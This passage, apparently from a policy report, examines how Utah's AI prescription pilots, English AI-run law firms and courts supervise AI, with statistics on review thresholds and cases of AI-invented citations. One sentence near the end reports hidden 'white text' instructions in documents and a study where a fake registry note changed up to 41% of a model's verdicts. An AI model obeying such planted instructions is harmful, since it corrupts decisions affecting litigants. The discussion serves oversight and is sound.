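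Utah's agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, is stricter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement with doctors over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. A system that agreed with doctors 97% of the time in the long run would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage, compared with about 89% for one that agreed 99% of the time. Even a crude threshold filters out weaker systems, and everyone can see afterwards whether the company met it.

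### What a clean record would prove

A phase with no serious errors sets only an upper limit on the true rate of such errors. If the rate is p, the chance that n cases contain no serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for p to find the highest rate reasonably compatible with an error-free record. For small rates the answer is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

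| Cases with no serious error | The true rate could be as high as | Chance of seeing no example of a one-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |

At 100,000 renewals a year, a rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors and a rate of 0.3% would mean 300. These are upper limits, and the true figures may be far lower. The first 250 cases are also a good test for common faults, because an error that affected one patient in 50 would have less than a 1% chance of going undetected.

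Phase Two exposes patients to any serious errors that went undetected in Phase One. If the true error rate were 1.2%, there would be about 12 serious errors among the next 1,000 patients, and a doctor would see each one only after the prescription had gone out. The contract sets no deadline for that review, so a doctor could review a case after the patient had started the tablets and still comply.

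The calculation also assumes that the reviewing doctors catch every error. If they catch only 60%, 250 clean reviews count as about 150, and the upper limit rises to 2%. It also assumes that later patients and software versions resemble those in the test.

The number of drugs weakens the evidence further, because 250 patients divided evenly over 192 drugs is 1.3 patients per drug. In practice, common drugs such as lisinopril would account for many of the cases and dozens of others would have none, so under the signed terms a Phase One with no problems could have released a drug that no doctor had ever seen the software renew. Counting by group helps somewhat, but the cardiovascular class alone had 42 entries at signing, which works out at about six prescriptions each. Lisinopril and nitroglycerin, a drug for chest pain, carry quite different risks, so cases of one can't substitute for cases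 of the other. A plan based on risk would include more reviewed cases for blood thinners than for vitamins.

### What Doctronic's first results show

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on the trial about three months after launch, in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It had received two monthly reports, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When the software and its supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

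The absence of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, because Doctronic must report any bad outcome it becomes aware of, but the contract doesn't require it to follow up with every patient. An annual review of clinical outcomes is part of Phase Three, which is late for a one-year contract.

The state published five months of results in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. Counting approval by either doctor, the agreement rate was 97%.

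The 97% agreement rate overstates the system's performance. The second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had disagreed with the software, so this review could raise the rate but never lower it. Doctors agreed with 69% of the refusals, and including those brings agreement across all cases to about 85%.

Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the standard in Legion's agreement. The comparison is rough, because a doctor who asks for more information hasn't found a dangerous renewal, and in most disagreements over refusals, the doctors thought the software was too cautious. Still, a pass mark agreed in advance would have helped in judging results like these. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The Office has since started an independent review.

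In a June 2026 letter to the chair of Utah's medical board, the American College of Physicians wrote that concordance rates on their own don't show that a tool is safe to use independently. Its main concern was that doctors sometimes discover a worsening condition or a complication when a patient asks to renew a prescription. A reviewer who sees only what the software collected may agree with it and miss the same problem. Hayat and colleagues' study of 500 Doctronic visits, which the company cited in its proposal to the state, has the same weakness.

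Doctronic was still in Phase One in August 2026, about eight months after launch. Its first term ran out in October. The Office said any continuation would be a new decision, not an automatic renewal, and its public answers didn't mention an extension.

### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. (The letter dates the agreement to 6 January, the day of the announcement, when the parties had in fact signed it more than ten weeks earlier.)

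The Board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because somebody has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this review, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Board also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients.

The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The heads of the Division and the Office replied that a doctor was approving every renewal, so the trial was already meeting the standard of care. Several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and the Office had adopted many of their changes. The two heads denied any financial interest in the outcome and reminded the Board that its role was advisory. In a footnote, they objected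 that the Board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

Much of this reply is about the present, but the Board was at least as worried about the later phases. A doctor's signature on every renewal makes Phase One reasonably safe, but it can't show that the software would be safe without one. The state announced the trial in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, where Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind it, described the principle as "doctor, not device". But in Phase Three, no doctor would look at 90% to 95% of renewals. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected to that aim from the start, arguing that AI should not renew prescriptions on its own and that federal regulators should not ignore the practice.

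The Board didn't get the suspension it sought, but it gained influence through an AI working group that now meets regularly with the Office and comments on new proposals. The Office also plans to have outside evaluators vet new applications. These changes address the complaint about consultation better than the state's letter did.

### How much of the patient's history is enough

The two sides compared the software with different doctors. The Board described a careful doctor who reassesses the patient at each renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its memorandum of 6 May, compared the software with what patients often get, including approvals from covering doctors who look at little of the record. Both descriptions are probably accurate for some patients, but nobody in the dispute gave figures for how common each is in Utah.

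The memorandum set out three options on health records:

- **Require them.** The software could renew a drug only if it retrieved the patient's record from another provider, or if she accepted a free video or phone appointment with a Doctronic clinician.
- **Encourage them.** Doctronic would recommend one of these on the first or second visit and, if the patient declined, record why.
- **Change nothing.**

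The Office chose encouragement over a requirement because it feared that a requirement would shut out the people who would benefit most. It cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also considered the harm from missed medicines, which one estimate links to 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, such as running out of refills or being unable to afford the drug. Renewal software could reduce only part of that 30%.

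The argument about access is weaker than it looks because the strict option already included a free appointment, which is what a person without a doctor lacks. That option would have excluded only patients who refused both the appointment and access to their records, although it would have required a good deal of clinicians' time from Doctronic.

The Office also reasoned that its drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposed that patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel have current laboratory results on file before each release. Under the proposal, the software would ask these patients about bleeding, recent procedures and other medicines before every renewal and send anyone who answered yes to a doctor. The first supply would last 30 days, with a doctor's visit and a kidney test at around day 90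 and a doctor's review twice a year after that. Patients taking prednisone long term would see a doctor at day 60 and then every three months.

Together, the proposals are a sensible compromise, with a light rule for most drugs and a strict one for the riskier ones. It is unclear how many of them took effect. The Office's public list of changes to the contract includes the new 250-prescription count and the deletion of the two drugs. It doesn't include the bleeding questions, the schedule of visits or the proposed removal of the malpractice disclaimer.

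### The federal question that Utah can't answer

Because Utah can't waive federal law, its agreements leave some questions open. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the newest Utah product is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before sale and, if so, whether it received that review. She also asks whether anyone but a licensed human may prescribe these drugs. All of these questions also apply to Doctronic.

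So far nobody has forced an answer to Gerke's questions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. That suits the companies but gives them little security, because the agency could reverse its position without any change in the law. The Office maintains that its agreements don't interfere with the FDA's powers, which is true but doesn't settle those questions.

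### Nolla and the first new prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised it to prescribe acne treatments through an app (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). This is the first Utah pilot in which software decides on a patient's initial prescription. Doctronic's patients have all already been diagnosed and prescribed a drug by a human clinician, whereas Nolla's software has to make the diagnosis itself from photographs of the face and structured questions.

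*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* is the Utah office's contract with Magic Health, Nolla's parent company. The table compares its terms and the published plan for the pilot with Doctronic's original contract.

| Term | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Diagnose acne, start treatment and refill it |
| Drugs | 192 at signing | A short list of creams and gels |
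| When the 12 months start | At signature | When patients can first use it |
| Prior review | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Retrospective review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients |
| Pass mark | None | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stop |
| Terms of service that limit liability | Not mentioned | Banned, and the state checks the terms before launch |
| Legal remedies expressly preserved | For anyone harmed | For anyone physically harmed |
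| Advertising | No use of patient data for it | Allowed if clearly labelled |
| Publicity about the contract | Only with the state's approval | Allowed, without implying endorsement |

Nolla is allowed to make the riskier kind of decision, but in a much narrower field. Its software chooses among treatments that doctors approved beforehand and can't prescribe tablets. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne (the hard stops in the table). The wrong cream will usually cause some irritation and delay effective treatment by a few weeks, whereas renewing a blood thinner for someone who is bleeding can kill them.

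The state also applied what it learned from Doctronic to Nolla's contract, which bans malpractice disclaimers like the one in Doctronic's terms of service. The Office now says publicly that all participating companies must accept this ban and either carry insurance or self-insure. Doctronic's contract, as signed, contains neither requirement. Nolla's contract is looser in other areas, such as advertising. Its sentence preserving legal remedies covers only physical harm, though other laws remain in force.

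Accounts of how Nolla's review works differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one doctor approving each prescription in the first stage, daily retrospective reviews in the second, and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, pilots of this type must have two independent doctors approve every prescription at first, then move to weekly retrospective reviews and finally to a monthly sample of at least 10%. A doctor who reviews cases daily could warn a patient with a bad reaction several days sooner than one who reviews them weekly.

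The pass mark improves on Doctronic's contract, but its 95% requirement is easy to meet. Nolla reports that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases before the pilot, so the company expects to meet the requirement from the first day. The rule about hard stops is more useful because it concerns the errors most likely to do harm, but its value depends on how many of the patients should be stopped. If ten of the first 100 patients were pregnant or had severe acne, and the software stopped all ten, it could still be missing as many as 26% of such patients in the long run. Deliberately adding test cases would show sooner how often the software misses them.

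Nolla's pilot also requires the company to report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, after which doctors automatically go back to approving every prescription. Doctronic's contract has no automatic return to prior review and relies on monthly reports and the Office's power to end the arrangement. The automatic return is probably the better safeguard, because officials don't have to decide, under pressure and with little information, whether one bad case justifies stopping a programme they approved.

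Federal law may cause more difficulty for Nolla than for Doctronic. Decision-support software loses its exemption from medical device rules if it analyses a medical image, and a photograph of a patient's face taken to diagnose acne looks much more like a medical image than a photograph of a pill bottle does.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the system was prescribing for some patients in October and began in the stage where doctors approve every prescription. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027. Utah approved two other companies at about the same time, August AI for prescription renewals and Expect Fitness for pelvic floor exercise plans, but neither had started by 8 October.

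## Authorising and supervising AI that does legal work

England lets software serve legal clients without any special rules for it. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) licenses the firm that runs the software, as it would any law firm, and holds named solicitors accountable for the output. Thomas (2026) reported in *Future of law* that no other country had followed by April 2026. An English licence contains almost nothing about the software, whereas Utah's prescription contracts list drugs and count cases. Most American states ban unlicensed practice and then argue about exceptions.

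### Garfield's licence and its limits

The SRA announced Garfield's approval in May 2025, but the licence dates from 14 March, according to the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*. The licence covers five reserved legal activities, including appearing in court, preparing conveyancing documents and probate, so it permits far more than the product does. Philip Young, the co-founder, is head of both legal practice and finance. He therefore both sells the service and answers to the regulator for it, which is common in small firms but leaves no independent check inside the firm.

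According to the SRA's announcement, Garfield's system can't propose case law and takes a step only when the client has approved it. The firm must monitor early claims more closely and carry insurance, and named solicitors are responsible for every output and for anything that goes wrong. Law Gazette reported that the regulator made the first two limits conditions of approval. The public register lists only general conditions, so an outsider can't tell whether Garfield would need permission to start citing cases.

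Banning case law removes a well-known source of error and sacrifices little, since most unpaid invoice claims depend on facts. The client's approval is a weaker safeguard. The plumber can confirm that he did the work and that the customer owes him £2,000, but he can't judge whether the particulars state a valid claim. *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*, from The Global Legal Post, notes that Garfield's website disclaims advice on the merits of a case. Yet the software checks whether the limitation period has expired and tells users whether they have a claim, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. A user who is told that a claim is in time could easily assume that it will probably succeed.

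At launch Young read every document himself, and he planned to check only a sample, chosen by risk, once he trusted the results. In April 2026 he told Thomas that a lawyer still checked documents written by a language model before they went out, but that lawyers rarely changed anything and the human check "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". He could be right if the system is accurate enough, but reviewers who have stopped reading carefully also change little. Garfield could find out which is happening by planting errors in some documents and seeing whether the reviewers catch them.

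The firm's best-known result came from a trial at Wandsworth County Court on 14 May 2026, in which Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, won £7,000 in unpaid fees and defeated a counterclaim. She paid Garfield about £400, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*. A human barrister argued the case, but Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* reported that no lawyer handled the pre-trial work. That is hard to reconcile with Young's account of lawyers checking documents.

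Garfield also drafted four witness statements for that trial. The barrister said the case depended on an oral agreement, so witnesses' memories were a large part of the evidence. The SRA forbids solicitors to influence the substance of evidence, but a language model that tidies a witness's notes can make an unsure witness sound certain without anyone intending it. A check of legal citations would not catch this kind of error.

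Slaughter and May reported that users had started more than 600 claims and that Garfield said it had "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000. That is roughly £830 per claim started. The total doesn't show how many users gave up, lost or settled for less than they were owed. Some debtors would also have paid after a formal letter from anyone.

### LawFairy and the rules that never vary

The SRA authorised LawFairy in February 2026, and the service opened in April with checks for more than 55 immigration and nationality routes, according to LawFairy (2026). Authorisation matters more here than for general debt advice, because UK law makes it an offence for an unqualified person to give immigration advice as a business.

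Raj Panasar, a former City law partner who learnt to code, wrote the immigration rules into the software as decision paths, so the same facts always produce the same result. An eligibility report costs £149. The Law Gazette reported that the firm uses generative AI only for the interface. That could still affect the result if the interface misreads the facts a user types in.

In Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, Panasar says that he and immigration lawyers tested the system thousands of times, and the article reports that it therefore needs no ongoing supervision. This is too optimistic, because tests show only that the code matched the law on the day of the test, and immigration rules change often. Panasar says he would adjust the code when the rules do, but that is a form of supervision, and it depends on his noticing every change.

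The SRA's guidance for firms, *Effective supervision*, includes a fictional case that applies well to LawFairy, although it involves no software. A conveyancing firm gives paralegals a template for advising buyers about leases. The developer changes its standard lease, nobody updates the template, and the supervising partner doesn't check the letters. The firm gives wrong advice for more than five years and pays a £15,000 fine.

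Sönke Lund, a lawyer whom Thomas interviewed, worries about cases that fall under an exception missing from the coded rules. LawFairy's Sebastian Jenks answers that the system flags questions of judgement, such as a person's credibility, for human input. This works only for exceptions that somebody thought to include.

*First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reports that LawFairy completed its first consumer case, a UK visa for a Swiss national, in November 2026. One success is little evidence of accuracy. A false "not eligible" is more worrying than a false "eligible", because a person who believes it may never apply, and no official decision would then expose the mistake.

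### Who conducts the litigation when software does the work

In September 2025 a High Court judge held, in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, that an unauthorised employee couldn't conduct litigation even under a solicitor's supervision. The ruling alarmed firms that relied on paralegals and left little scope for software to conduct litigation.

The Court of Appeal took a more permissive view on 31 March 2026, ruling that unauthorised people may perform litigation tasks on behalf of an authorised person who remains responsible for those tasks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks*. The authorised person is then the one "carrying on" the litigation, provided she properly directs, manages, supervises and controls the work.

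*Mazur* was about employees. Software has no legal personality, so it can't hold an authorisation or take responsibility, and a solicitor must do both. It is unsettled how little a solicitor can do and still be directing the work. Akber Datoo, a Law Society council member, imagines a system that picks the next procedural step, writes the claim and triggers filing while a solicitor only nominally reviews the work. He compares the solicitor to a fuse, which doesn't direct the current but burns out when something fails.

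The Law Society asked for urgent advice on this, as Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur* reported. Only two short paragraphs of the SRA's revised guidance cover AI, and they call for human review and an authorised person with ultimate responsibility. The guidance on human teams is more useful. A solicitor can give instructions case by case, or design a standard process that refers unusual matters to her. For routine, low-risk work she may check a small sample, as long as the sample includes work that nobody asked her to look at.

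Garfield's hand-written court procedure could serve as such a process, provided fixed triggers, like a part payment or a counterclaim, send the file to a solicitor.

The guidance also warns that the SRA may act where an unauthorised person makes substantive decisions or determines strategy. If the same limit applies to software, a system may draft a reply to the customer's counterclaim, but a solicitor should decide whether to fight or settle. The solicitor also needs enough time to supervise the system. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* gives an example of ineffective supervision in which a solicitor with her own cases reviews ten paralegals' work every few months, and software can produce far more work than ten paralegals.

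Firms are already combining AI and human work in different ways. Conclusive Legal, which offers fixed-price litigation, opened on 24 November 2026 and describes itself as AI-powered but "human first", according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

### The American ban and its exceptions

Two American states have made unusual room for new providers. Arizona's Supreme Court abolished its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms from 2021. A technology company can own a firm there if the firm has a compliance lawyer, but lawyers still have to provide the legal services. Utah's Supreme Court went further in 2020. It set up a trial programme, due to end in 2027, in which it can waive practice rules for approved companies, including some whose software works without a lawyer. (This is separate from the state office that approved Doctronic.)

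Arizona's reform changes who can profit from legal work, while Utah's can change who or what does the work. Utah's approach is closer to England's, but its waiver comes with monitoring for harm to consumers, whereas England relies more on the solicitor's existing duties.

Elsewhere, courts and legislators are working out what to do about general chatbots. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The lawsuit is an odd test of licensing rules, which exist mainly to protect people from bad advice, because the woman's opponent brought it.

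A New York bill, S7263, would make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Telling users that they were talking to a chatbot would not remove the liability. Texas, by contrast, exempted software that carried a clear notice after the Quicken case. The New York bill would give users a remedy, but a company could respond by making its chatbot refuse any question about a tenant's own lease.

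The Federal Trade Commission has used consumer law instead. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", and the Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the output matched a human lawyer's. The final order, in 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming that its service performs like a lawyer without evidence. Requiring companies to have evidence for their advertising is easier to enforce than a definition of legal practice, but it doesn't address chatbots whose makers claim little about them.

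### The lawyer's duty to check

The rules are clearer when a lawyer uses AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applies existing duties of competence, confidentiality, honesty to the court and supervision to generative AI. It lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on contract summaries may need to check less of its next summary, but she still has to correct false statements of law before they reach a judge. The opinion is influential but not binding, because each state sets its own rules.

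The leading English judgment is *Ayinde*, from June 2025, which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five authorities that didn't exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that worse conduct could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation.

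The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice of 17 August, tells solicitors that relying on AI would not excuse them. They should be sure that each case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances the argument. The notice also warns against putting client information into tools without proper safeguards. It cites a tribunal's remark that pasting client letters into ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain". A firm can lose control of the information this way, though the remark overstates what happens technically.

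A lawyer can use AI carefully without always disclosing it. The Civil Justice Council's *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) quotes the judges' own guidance, which says there is no general reason for a lawyer to mention AI that she has used responsibly. Deka Chambers' *The Dekagram* (2026) reports that the Technology and Construction Court's new guide advises lawyers to disclose it if in doubt. Disclosure may prompt a judge to look more closely, but it doesn't correct false citations.

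In *Cork v Smith* (2026), Pinsent Masons, a large firm, misled the High Court by relying on a rule that didn't exist. When the court questioned it, the firm used AI again to explain the rule away, according to Clarkslegal. The senior associate and the partner didn't know that their junior colleague had used AI, so checking only work labelled as AI wouldn't have caught the error. Neither checked the rule's text, even though the tool had prompted the firm to do so. The judge publicly admonished the firm, which had reported itself to the SRA, but decided against contempt proceedings for the junior.

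American courts have moved from small fines towards heavier penalties for lawyers who file material fabricated by AI. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely reported case. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that fines weren't deterring others. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 that September.

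Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It held more than 700 cases worldwide by December 2025 and has grown since. Many involve people without lawyers. The count doesn't measure an error rate, and a rise may reflect wider use of AI or greater suspicion among judges.

### Checking a draft before it goes out

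A lawyer checking an AI draft must establish four things about each authority. Software can do most of the work for the first and progressively less for the others.

| Question | What software can do | What the lawyer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | Match the name, court, year and number against a legal database | Look into anything missing, since some real judgments are unreported |
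| Does it support the claim? | Find the passage and compare quotations word for word | Read it in context and decide whether it covers these facts |
| Is it still good law? | Flag appeals, later criticism and amendments | Decide whether the change affects this point |
| Has the draft left out contrary authority? | Search for opposing cases and exceptions | Judge which ones matter, and accept that no search proves there are none |

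To find out whether a citation is real, the checker should search a separate legal database rather than ask the chatbot that produced it. She should match every detail, because an invented case can carry the number of a genuine one. If the search finds nothing, she should investigate further before concluding that the case is invented, because some real judgments are unreported, such as the Wandsworth judgment in Garfield's favour.

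A convincing draft does the most damage on the later questions. Suppose the plumber's customer paid nothing for seven years and then sent £200. The software drafts an argument that this payment restarted the limitation period, citing section 29 of the Limitation Act 1980. The section exists, is in force, and allows a part payment to restart the period. But under a later subsection, a payment can't revive an expired claim, so a checker who stops after three questions will approve a claim that should fail.

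She could catch this by giving a second tool the facts, but not the draft, asking it for the customer's best arguments that the debt is out of time, and reading what it finds. English solicitors must draw the court's attention to relevant authorities "of which you are aware", so the duty doesn't literally require them to search for others. But competent advice usually does require a search, because the opponent will be looking too.

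Sampling is a poor way to check citations, though it may be enough for supervising routine letters. If each citation had a 2% chance of being invented, independently of the rest, a document with 20 citations would have a 33% chance of containing at least one invented citation. If there were just one, checking five of the 20 would usually miss it. Every citation therefore needs the first check, that the cited source exists, which is also the easiest to automate.

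The same software can make the lawyer less careful. In Stanford's test of legal research tools, some answers cited real cases for points the cases didn't support. A lawyer can easily mistake a green tick that means only "this case exists" for approval of the whole sentence. A better display would show the tick beside the relevant passage and mark the case's support for the point as unchecked until the lawyer has read that passage.

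### Cheap help, or confident mistakes

Young built Garfield after seeing his brother-in-law, a plumber, write off unpaid bills because the courts cost too much. He also says that Taquidir couldn't afford lawyers and that her case wouldn't have existed without the software.

People can also do badly with AI. A litigant who relied on Grapple Law, a consumer platform that helps people write legal letters, brought an injury claim against an employer. The court struck out the claim and ordered him to pay £3,500. In *AI in the dock*, Laight and Laver (2026) list faults including disregard for the limitation period and missing medical evidence and key facts. Their firm acted for the defence, and it isn't clear whether the software missed the deadline or the claimant ignored a warning. Either way, a service that refused to draft an apparently late claim without a lawyer's advice might have saved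 him the money.

Bad AI advice can also cost money for the opponents of the litigants who use it. Leathes Prior's *The case of the fake cases* describes a claimant whose written argument relied on a case that no one could find, after she had cited another fake one. gexall (2026), on the blog Civil Litigation Brief, reported a "skeleton" argument from ChatGPT that ran to 300 pages and 132,000 words. The opponent has to pay someone to read such a document.

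These stories don't show how often the software succeeds or causes harm, but they suggest that its freedom should depend on the stakes. The loser of a small claim normally pays limited costs, so the plumber may lose some fees and a day over a mistaken debt claim. A mistake about an eviction or a visa can leave someone without a home or the right to stay in the country. LawFairy works with more exact rules than most litigation does, but in an area where errors do more harm, so a low price and consistent answers aren't enough to justify light supervision.

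A ban on software advice would prevent some of these mistakes but leave people with no help. England's arrangement seems better for narrow tasks because the client of an authorised firm has a named solicitor, an insurer behind the firm and usually access to the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints. But it does not cover most general legal advice. A chatbot can tell the plumber that his seven-year-old debt is still enforceable without offering any of those protections, and if the SRA makes authorised services much slower or more expensive, he is more likely to ask the chatbot.

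## Using AI in judging, arbitration and evidence

The plumber chose to use Garfield, and his customer can throw away its letters, but neither can ignore the judgment if the claim goes to court. A judgment binds people who never agreed to how the judge reached it, and the state enforces it by taking money, a home or somebody's freedom. The judge's reasons are part of what makes this lawful. They give the losing side something to challenge, and a higher court can overturn a decision because the reasons are missing or bad, even if the result might have been right.

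Sir Geoffrey Vos made a similar distinction in an April 2026 lecture as head of civil justice in England and Wales. Vos (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* that a government may use AI to set someone's pension, but a court is that person's last chance to challenge the figure. He would let machines make judicial decisions only with the parties' informed consent and after a change in the law. He also calls it "massively difficult" to say whether a machine could be the independent and impartial tribunal that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees.

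Yet he expects software to decide many routine cases, at first with the parties' agreement and soon as a matter of course, because it will be quicker and cheaper. This makes consent less meaningful, because a claimant who can have a machine's ruling this afternoon or a judge's in a year may accept the machine's without thinking it fair.

### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial formula that predicts reoffending by comparing a defendant with groups of past offenders. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores.

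Loomis appealed on three grounds: he couldn't check the formula's accuracy because its developer, Northpointe, kept it secret; the scores described groups rather than him; and the formula took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* in July 2016.

On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis could see his scores and check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 arrests. He could have corrected a wrong number that way, but he couldn't argue that the formula gave arrests too much weight, because he had no way to find out how much weight they got. The court also accepted that including sex as a factor made predictions more accurate, although the two sides disagreed about how the formula used it.

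The court allowed judges to consider a score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting the terms of probation, or assessing whether someone would be safe under supervision in the community. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score has to warn the judge that:

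- the developer has withheld how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether the formula rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- the formula uses a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring as populations change;
- Northpointe designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

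These limits are hard to apply. For Loomis, deciding that he wouldn't be safe in the community was much the same as deciding to imprison him. A judge who reads the warnings learns that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, so she can't correct for the error.

The court also relied on the trial judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but he said this after the fact, and nobody can check it by having him decide the case again without having seen the score. A state could still test the effect of scores across many cases by leaving them out of a randomly chosen half of the reports. It could also count how often judges depart from the scores. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with about 10% of scores, so if the judges in a courthouse never disagreed, that would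 be a reason to worry that they were deferring to the scores.

Two justices wrote separate opinions. One insisted that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, though only the judge concerned could know which had happened. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, where an appeal court could read the discussion. She added that the court had turned down Northpointe's offer of a brief, and that the justices then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

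The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. That year a Kansas appeals court ordered a new sentencing hearing for a man who hadn't been allowed to see his full risk assessment. The Wisconsin and Kansas courts both expected defendants to see the information about them, but the Wisconsin court did not require anyone to show them the formula.

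### Drafts that became court orders

A language model can write the judgment itself as well as supply a number. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name. It accepts AI for summarising long texts and for administrative work, but doesn't recommend it for legal research or analysis. It also warns of "white text", instructions in a document that are invisible to human readers. Sadhu and colleagues changed up to 41% of a model's verdicts with a fake registry note, which suggests that such instructions could work.

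Judges must also read the underlying documents themselves, which cancels much of the time saved by a summary. A judge who skipped the documents would break the guidance, but the parties would be unlikely to find out, because judges don't generally have to describe the research behind a judgment. One argument for this privacy is that judges have never had to list what their assistants did, and a judgment should be assessed on its stated reasons. But it leaves the parties less able to object than Loomis was, because he at least knew about his score.

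Sir Colin Birss, a senior English judge, described a safer use in the New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). The judge writes the judgment as usual, and AI then suggests changes to anonymise it, which the judge can accept or reject. Because the judgment is already written, the software can't affect who wins. It could still miss a detail that identifies a child, so the judge has to check the rest of the text as well as the suggested changes.

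In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges had to withdraw decisions that contained AI errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities case on 30 June. Three weeks later, defence lawyers pointed out that it contained statements the defendants denied making, quotations that weren't in the cases cited, and wrong accounts of how earlier cases had ended, according to a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley, 2025). MeriTalk reported that Judge Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the law and cited declarations by four people unconnected with the case.

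An intern in one federal judge's office and a law clerk in another's had used AI to help draft rulings that the judges then signed, according to The Washington Times (2025). Judge Wingate said his clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025). Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reported that both judges said the decisions had gone out without their chambers' usual review.

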